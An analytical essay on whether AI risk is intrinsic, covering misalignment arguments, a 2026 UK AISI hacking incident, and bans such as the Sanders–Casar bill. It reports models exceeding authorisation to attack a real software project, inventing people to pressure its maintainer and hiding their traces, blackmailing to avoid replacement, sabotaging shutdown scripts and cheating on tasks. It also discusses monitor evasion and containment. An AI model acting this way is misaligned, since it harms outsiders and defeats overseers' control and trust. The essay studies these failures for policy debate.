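Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for treating people as onlookers. He argues that people who lose work and status get angry and organize, as the Luddites did when these English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers AI displaces, he adds, will often be highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. He also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, because the European Union has strong worker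 protections, China's Communist Party controls its companies tightly, and the United States has left AI largely unregulated. Disempowerment in one of them need not spread to the others.

Differences between countries seem a stronger reason than popular resistance to expect citizens to keep power. Resistance is likely, but it can fail. The Luddites lost after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Strikes have worked better than riots, but a strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work. If countries differ, people would have somewhere to flee to and a working example to copy.

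Those differences also make it harder to show that disempowerment would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as existential only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Past dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused to shoot, workers shut down the economy, foreign armies invaded, or the dictator died and his successors changed course, as in Spain after Francisco Franco's death in 1975. Replacing soldiers and workers with AI would rule out the first two. A foreign invasion would still be possible unless one state had overwhelming military power. The ruler would still die eventually, but he could leave behind AI systems with orders to continue his policies.

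## The argument that some of the risk is intrinsic to the technology

Some researchers think nobody knows how to build very capable AI that can be relied on to follow orders. If they are right, the danger would remain regardless of who owned the AI, what they wanted from it or how they shared the profits. A dictator who left AI systems with orders to continue his policies, for example, could not be sure they would obey him after he died.

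### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

The claim that AI carries an intrinsic risk, one that remains as long as the technology exists, could mean that rules on AI's use can't remove the risk, that no known engineering can, or that no policy can. People often infer the claim about policy from the other two, but it doesn't follow.

Asbestos is an example of a technology with intrinsic risk. Its fibers cause cancer whether they come from a state-owned mine in the Soviet Union or a private one in Canada. Careful handling reduces the danger but does not eliminate it, and no engineer found a way to make the fibers harmless while keeping them useful. Governments can still keep such a problem from growing by banning the technology, as dozens of countries have done with new asbestos.

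The same point in symbols: let *q* be the chance that somebody builds AGI in a given period, and *r* the chance that it then causes a catastrophe that no rule on use and no known engineering would prevent. The intrinsic risk is

$$q \times r$$

In the earlier numerical example, AGI was certain to exist and 5 percentage points of the risk were intrinsic, so *q* was 100% and *r* was 5%. A law on how AGI is used changes neither number. A policy that lowered *q* to 40% would cut the intrinsic risk to 2%. A delay might also lower *r*, because engineers could discover new methods.

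To show that no policy can help, someone would have to show that governments can't affect whether or when anyone builds AGI, which is a claim about politics rather than technology. The investor George Soros comes close to making this claim. Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?* summarizes his view that rules on AI would have to be "globally enforceable", which he considers unattainable while open and closed societies are in conflict. People who propose not building superintelligence disagree.

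### The misalignment argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has three main premises:

1. Training does not reliably produce the goals that an AI system's makers intend.
2. A very capable system with other goals would have reason to resist correction.
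3. People could not contain such a system.

If all three are true, the danger does not depend on who owns or uses the system. A public-spirited ministry would use the same training methods as a greedy corporation and lose control of the system for the same reason.

MIRI states the conclusion with great confidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, quote its claim that misaligned superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more cautious. It does not rely on an intelligence explosion, and it gives a probability for each step by 2070, assuming that the previous steps have happened:

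| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
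| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If the first two steps are taken for granted, the remaining four give

$$0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 10\%$$

Someone who was 95% sure of each of those four steps would instead get about 81%. Yudkowsky has long complained that splitting an argument into many steps produces misleadingly low totals, because people hesitate to put any step near 100%. That is a fair warning, but the table at least shows that the disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a system that had begun to seek power.

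### Whether training produces the intended goals

Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well. They don't write its goals, and many different goals could lead to the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who drink zero-calorie soda.

In July 2026, Britain's AISI got unplanned evidence from a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, a model took unauthorized action on the internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence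 of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about 21%.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the right instructions, and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it has been given. A useful assistant must also respect obvious limits that nobody thought to write down.

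In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Models on long tasks work from a summary of their earlier work, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

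This gap between answers and actions is the most worrying result. Alignment training may have taught the model what to say about harm without reliably affecting what it does during a long, difficult task. Its bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training favored finishing tasks, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

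The incident supports the premise that training can fail to produce the intended goals, but it doesn't support the full account in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Mythos 5 was apparently trying to solve the exercise, as AISI had asked, and it ignored the people in its way. That is less strange than a machine with goals nobody would recognize, but it could still be very dangerous in a system with much more power.

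Later models did better, at least on the surface. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
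| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could mean that Anthropic largely fixed the problem. But its newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested for alignment, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Among OpenAI's models, attacks became more common as capability grew. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is hard to interpret, though, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

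*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for optimism. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for better ways to train small open models that showed one of ten known failures, such as deception, flattery or power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but those researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

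In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If a weaker model can help align a stronger one, people might be able to repeat the process up to AGI and beyond.

Agents can only work on failures that somebody knows how to measure, and a system clever enough to hide a bad goal would score well. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, the kind that may have contributed to Mythos 5's behavior. In experiments on flattery, the agents' methods reduced the failure but didn't eliminate it, closing between 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

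*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) describes a further danger: even if the AIs doing the research are honest, their work could contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then release the next model in the mistaken belief that they had aligned it. Unnoticed errors are most likely on questions with no clear test of success, such as whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts even though a computer could score each one.

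The premise is true of current methods in the sense that matters for policy, since no developer can promise that a very capable model will have the goals the developer intended. It is much less clear whether this will always be true, because researchers are making progress on the failures they can measure.

### Whether a capable system would resist correction

In the classic argument, a system with the wrong goal resists correction because that goal is less likely to be achieved if engineers change it. Suppose the goal would be 30% achieved if the system accepted correction, fully achieved if it resisted successfully, and not achieved if it resisted and failed. Resistance is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 30%. A weak system with a 5% chance would cooperate, while a stronger one with the same goal and a 60% chance would resist. This is why pessimists are not very reassured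 by the good behavior of today's models.

The calculation assumes that the system's overriding goal is a long-term result. A system whose only goal was to finish the current task, or that also valued honesty and obedience, might have little reason to resist. The evidence from real models is mixed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals were misaligned. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and that Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one scenario. The same year, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

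All of these situations were artificial, and some gave the model few other options. More recent failures don't fit the theory neatly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled material and coached whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower involves disobeying somebody, but it isn't obviously self-protection.

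The July incident included some resistance to oversight. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. But none of the models tried to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems. Current models sometimes evade people who get in the way of a task, but there is little evidence yet that any model has a lasting goal it protects across tasks.

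### Whether people could contain it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can expect a superintelligence to win without knowing how it would do so. Similarly, a person playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be quite sure of losing. However, chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system would start with no army or factory, in a data center whose power supply people control.

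Containment barely worked in July 2026. UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier, and a general security system detected it, not one designed to monitor the models. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic has had similar incidents. In one set of tests, Anthropic had told its model that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior there, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

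These were failures of ordinary security, which better engineering can largely fix. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Other AI models can also watch a capable one. A superintelligence would need to defeat all these defenses, including the models guarding it. But people would have to keep the defenses working for as long as the system existed. Models can already break into a well-defended simulated network for less than $200.

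*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes the stronger claim that the control problem can't be solved and that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI". One of its arguments is the paradox that a perfectly obedient machine can't comply with an order to disobey, whatever it does. This proves that no machine can follow every order, but a machine that reported the contradiction would be controllable enough for most purposes.

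His better argument is that a small chance of failure is not good enough when one failure could end humanity. If controlled superintelligence had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the chance over a century would be

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

If the yearly chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the chance over a century would be about 0.01%, which many people would accept. Even if perfect control is impossible, that doesn't establish whether the actual risk is this low or higher.

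People might also be able to turn a dangerous system off but not want to. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, asked the computer scientist David Krueger why humans couldn't just pull the plug. Krueger compared it to burning fossil fuels, which people could also stop but find hard to give up because so many of them benefit. In his scenario, dozens of companies run mines, factories and robots with AI, and there is no obvious time or place to intervene. This scenario is more believable than a single machine outwitting everyone on Earth. It also makes containment partly a political problem, which regulation could help to solve.

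### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Even perfectly obedient AI could carry an intrinsic risk. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks people worry too much about whether humans control superintelligence and too little about how much power it gives to whoever controls it. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann wrote of technological power that "its danger is intrinsic", because useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate.

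Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people have no way to undo an invention once it is made.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and it is a lucky fact about nature that these are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people. Regulating glass and metal would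 be hopeless, and banning the relevant physics would draw attention to it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. He calls the world semi-anarchic because states can't reliably prevent crimes before they happen, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy the world. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. That threshold is below extinction, so the hypothesis, even if true, would not by itself establish an existential risk.

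AI could be a black ball itself, or it could help people draw one sooner. Nielsen calls a cheap, simple method of causing a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". He thinks that someone will probably discover one if science continues under existing institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen much sooner. He admits that this is partly an intuition. He also points out that if a human can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. That explains why pessimists can't give the best examples, but people could use the same excuse for any unfounded fear.

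Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safer. Governments could slow dangerous research, though somebody would probably continue it. They could try to change people's motives, but this would have to work on almost everyone. For easy nukes, he thinks the world might need extremely effective preventive policing. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officials look at anything suspicious and send the police if necessary. He does not propose this for today, and he warns that it could create "turnkey totalitarianism".

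This surveillance would greatly reduce liberty, even if officials were honest. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each day, in a world of eight billion people, strangers would watch recordings of 800,000 innocent people every day. Many of those recordings would come from bedrooms or doctors' offices. Nobody could meet a journalist or organize a strike without the government knowing. A dishonest government could use the recordings to find its opponents before they acted.

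Surveillance on this scale might not lower the total risk, because it could lead to a permanent world dictatorship, which is one of the catastrophes the policy is supposed to prevent. In the earlier example, the risk was 4% from misuse and 3% from concentrated power. If surveillance ended misuse but raised the risk from concentrated power above about 6.9%, the total risk would be higher than before.

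The danger of an invention also depends on what else exists when it appears. Nielsen notes that a pathogen that would devastate one population might do little harm to another that is already immune, and that it matters whether people build a defense before or after the weapon. DNA screening and better ventilation could make some otherwise catastrophic technologies less dangerous without mass surveillance. He worries most about "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection against those might be not to develop the science that leads to them.

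### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs extraordinary measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining under human control. Electric motors took around 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes can kill, which would give institutions time to learn.

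Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A system can do great damage only if it has access to money, weapons or infrastructure, however intelligent it is, and people can decide how much access to give it. Making it share human values is only one way to make it safe. Engineers already protect other systems with limited permissions, audits and automatic shutoffs. They doubt that a machine would destroy the world by taking an order too literally, because a system with such poor judgment would fail at smaller jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

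They prefer policies that help society withstand many kinds of failure. They argue that restricting AI to a few approved developers could make things worse by concentrating power and leaving everyone dependent on those developers' security. This is a strong argument against anything like the surveillance Bostrom discusses, which would require people to give up much of their freedom on the basis of speculation.

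The July incident partly supports them, since ordinary code review stopped the attack, but it also weakens two of their arguments. When the researchers asked, Mythos 5 could usually recognize that its attack would harm a real person, so the problem was not the kind of poor judgment that would show up early in small jobs. Nobody had given it authority over the software project, either. It tried to get that authority by deceiving people. Limited permissions would have helped, but even AISI, whose job is to study dangerous AI, had not updated its permissions as models improved.

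Slow adoption also offers little protection inside AI companies, which put their own models to work on research almost immediately. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, though it accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct. Better security and limited permissions would be useful whoever is right. They will be enough if AI is a normal technology, but if it isn't, they may work only until a system is capable enough to get around them.

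### Whether the roots are social

Krueger agrees with the pessimists about how dangerous AI is but disagrees about why. He thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the present course, yet he told Mattila that the source of many of the problems is "more likely to be social than technical". Many people fear that an engineering mistake will produce an AI that ruthlessly pursues something other than human welfare. Krueger thinks companies might build such an AI on purpose, because a system that pursues profit ruthlessly would outcompete one that doesn't.

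The same pressure would apply to everyone who uses AI. Companies and countries that kept people in charge of decisions would lose to those that let AI decide. Krueger, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes this pressure as "adopt or die". The winners would have more money but less say in how their AI spent it.

Krueger gives a social explanation of the risk, but he doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough to address it. A rule that a human must approve important decisions would be very hard to enforce, because people can run AI on their own computers and, by his estimate, downloadable versions of dangerous systems appear within about a year. Enforcement would take unprecedented surveillance, which he considers dangerous in itself. He would rather get rid of the most advanced chips and the means of making them. He also believes the risk has technical causes as well as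 social ones, because alignment, safety testing and understanding how models work are unsolved problems that could take decades.

Mattila, who is sceptical of both doom and government power, answers that a billion very poor people still live without much modern technology, so AI is unlikely to reach everywhere. He also thinks that people who want to restrict basic freedoms should first show how the catastrophe would happen. Krueger replies that those who don't adopt AI will be at the mercy of those who do. He seems right about who would hold power, but his reply does not establish that everyone would die.

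### Capitalism as the source of the danger

Socialist writers have a more specific explanation for the pressure Krueger describes. Karl Marx argued in *Capital* that competition forces capitalists to behave in certain ways, whether or not they are good people, because those who behave otherwise will go out of business. Garrison Lovely applies similar reasoning to AI companies in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the Marxist scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider whether AI could eventually let capitalism continue without human workers.

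On this view, a corporation is already something like a misaligned machine. It pursues profit, resists attempts to stop it and takes no responsibility for harm to outsiders. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made this comparison in 2017, suggesting that technology executives imagine superintelligence as ruthless because their own companies behave that way. Other critics of the industry also distrust markets but do not share the fear of extinction. The Distributed AI Research Institute, one of the groups that Oldenburg and Papyshev examine, rejects market-driven values and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems, but it focuses on present harms.

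The socialist explanation accounts for a lot of the risk. Companies release models early because their rivals might do so first, and they spend much more on making models capable than on making them safe. The explanation may even help account for the attack by Mythos 5. Customers pay for AI that completes tasks, so companies have a commercial reason to reward task completion in training, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that such rewards led the model to rationalize the attack.

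If a public laboratory with no shareholders, customers or rivals trained a very capable system that deceived its makers, this would show that misalignment can occur without competition for profit. The laboratory would still have to reward the system for finishing tasks, because a model that doesn't finish tasks can't cure diseases or run a power grid for the public. Abolishing capitalism would therefore not change the first premise of the misalignment argument.

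Scientists made such a mistake with another technology in 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb designed at the government's Los Alamos laboratory. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly contribute to the explosion. Radioactive fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody was trying to make a profit, and the lithium would have reacted the same way whoever owned the bomb.

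A misaligned public system would not show that profit is irrelevant, however. A public laboratory that discovered the deception could stop, while a company might release the system anyway for fear of losing to a rival. Some invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose that 30% of very capable systems are misaligned whoever builds them. When tests reveal the problem, a company releases the system anyway half the time, and a public laboratory does so a tenth of the time. Both release every misaligned system that passes the tests. The chance that a misaligned system gets out is then:

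| Share of misaligned systems that tests catch | Company | Public laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 3% |
| Half | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| None | 30% | 30% |

How much public ownership reduces the risk depends on how many problems tests catch. If they catch everything, it removes four fifths of the risk and the socialists are mostly right, but if they catch nothing, it makes no difference, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the danger doesn't depend on who builds the system. Newer models increasingly detect signs that they are in a test, so the share of problems that tests catch could be falling.

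Socialists can answer that a laboratory free from competition would take longer, invent better tests and build fewer misaligned systems. This is plausible, but public ownership alone would not free the laboratory from competition. Los Alamos hurried in 1954 because the Soviet Union, which had abolished private industry, was also building hydrogen bombs.

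## Bans and pauses as democratic policy

If neither public ownership nor rules on use would make very capable AI safe, a government can still ban its development. Until 2026, calls for such a ban came mostly in open letters. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress.

### Bans, pauses and conditional halts

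A ban forbids an activity until the legislature repeals the law. A pause stops it for a limited time, and a conditional halt stops it until somebody meets a stated condition, such as proving that a system is safe. Licensing leaves the activity legal for applicants who qualify. These policies differ in practice in what happens if officials do nothing. Work resumes when a six-month pause expires, but a conditional halt continues. Under licensing, an official who does nothing holds up a particular company, which will press for a decision.

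The names of these measures can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of an earlier Sanders bill, quotes two well-known appeals. The first, a 2023 open letter, asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The second, whose signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, but only until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. The bill itself would stop data center construction until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress passes such laws so rarely that this moratorium might work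 much like a ban.

A company can also promise to halt its own work. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if one company stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. A promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it hurts business gives little protection, but Anthropic's reasoning is a good argument for a law, which would stop its American rivals too. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar similarly says that letting companies choose their own level of risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

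### What the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines it as a system that either outperforms humans cognitively in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that only matched people across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

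The bill also bans AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six of these traits and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The ban covers use inside a company as well as public release, so unlike the laws already in force, the bill could stop a model before a company used it to help build its successor.

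Developers of systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations would also have to pause at once until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. They would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, which amounts to licensing.

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The threat of prison partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because an executive whose company can't pay for a catastrophe still has a strong personal reason to avoid causing one.

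### Whether today's models would be illegal

A system that beats people at most tasks is closer to AGI than to superintelligence as usually defined. The bill would therefore permanently ban much of what AI companies are openly trying to build, and perhaps something they have already built. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, the day Sanders announced the ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

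Whether Astra would be illegal under the first definition depends on whom officials compare it with. Suppose a model beats a typical person at 70 out of 100 tasks but the best specialists at only 30. It would be superintelligent, and therefore illegal, if officials compared it with a typical person, but legal if they compared it with the best specialists. Officials would also have to decide how to weight the tasks, which matters a great deal when a model can prove new theorems but has a poor long-term memory.

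The second definition describes what people actually fear, but no examiner can safely test for it. A system that failed at a simulated takeover might have failed on purpose, and after a real one there might be no agency left to enforce the law. In practice officials would have to look for simpler abilities that a takeover would require. The precursor traits are an attempt to list them, and today's models already show several:

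| Forbidden trait | Closest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| Getting around restrictions to hack computers | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network in every run that finished |
| Deceiving humans | Mythos 5 invented several people to press a software maintainer |
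| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, but a laboratory trial of older models found no clear benefit |
| Modifying its own functions | Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for another model, which is close but not the same |

A court would have to decide whether a model counts as having a trait that its safeguards normally block. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into the network with its safeguards off. But the bill's sponsors seem to have little doubt that today's models have the traits it covers. Reason points out that their press release described these models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that account, the bill would outlaw the leading models as soon as it took effect.

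Reason objects that this would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it had done. There is precedent for this in American law, which makes it a crime to possess the smallpox virus, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, even if nobody falls ill. It makes little sense to wait for harm that might leave no survivors.

A stronger objection is that developers might break the law without knowing it, because they often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. A laboratory, by contrast, can tell whether a vial contains smallpox. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so researchers might avoid testing their models for fear of being prosecuted if one turned out to be good at deception. Congress could fix this by protecting developers who test for the traits at set points during training, stop when they find one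 and report it promptly. Congress would also need a rule for people who have already downloaded open-weight models with some of these abilities.

The sponsors may accept outlawing the leading models, since Sanders says he wants to "hit the brakes". But Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Under the sponsors' early summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could repair a model instead of destroying it. Removal might work for a tendency to resist shutdown, but it would be much harder for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as writing and fixing software.

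### How long the pause would last

The pause can end once the government is ready, even if no one has shown that the technology is safe. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving jobs in the department empty. Vacancies left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, with too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. A president who disliked the pause could fill the jobs with friends of the industry and issue weak rules within months.

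An earlier research pause gives some idea of how long a pause on AGI development might last under well-meaning officials. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, until it had a policy for reviewing them. It lifted the pause more than three years later, in December 2017.

If the AI pause also lasted three years, better algorithms could let developers train much more capable models without crossing the compute threshold. The ban on precursor traits would still cover a dangerous model of any size, if somebody tested it. The list of traits may therefore matter more than the threshold in a long pause, even though it is vaguer.

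### The bill's prospects and the narrower alternatives

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump has told the United Nations that he opposes a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Whoever wins the midterms, he could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. Even so, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants a "more measured approach".

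In November, the day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Casar turned to a narrower proposal and posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. Such a ban targets the intelligence explosion, so people could still use existing models for medicine, but also for most kinds of misuse. It would also do little about gradual disempowerment except give people more time to prepare.

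When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which according to Reason mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A definition is what the skinny bill would need most. If it banned only research with no human involvement, developers could comply by having someone click "approve", while a ban on any AI help with AI research would cover tools that programmers use every day. A middle option would be to limit AI's share of the research or how much it speeds up the work, though estimates of the speed-up are still very uncertain.

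Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is more specific in one respect, because it would forbid models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, as well as models that recursively self-improve. An examiner could check for altered shutdown controls much more easily than for recursive self-improvement. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays a summary of the bill that Khanna gave to CNBC. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity, so it is a conditional halt followed by licensing. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards or logs would face criminal penalties. The auditors may be the most valuable part, because it is hard to enforce a ban from outside the company where the banned activity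 happens.

### Keeping tools and giving up AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, doubts that rules on use could make AGI safe. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he argues that training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against some criminals but does nothing about mass unemployment or concentrated power, which would come from customers using the product as its makers intended. He expects that very capable AI would make far too many dangers possible on a new scale, that someone would profit from causing them, and that existing institutions would not prevent them.

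Aguirre therefore wants to stop AI from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent at one task, and it runs only when a scientist uses it. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. He would allow tools like these. His wider proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), puts the strictest legal liability on systems that are strong in all three. It would also cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders bill, and running speed at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

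This preserves far more of AI's benefits than a general ban would, and for many purposes people don't need a machine that can do everything. But autonomy is very easy to add. Anyone with a general model that only answers questions can write a short program that feeds its answers back to it and lets it use a computer. The speed limit also looks loose. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion operations to produce each token, so it could stay within the limit while producing

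$$\frac{10^{20}}{2 \times 10^{12}} = 50\ \text{million}$$

tokens a second, enough for a very large team of agents.

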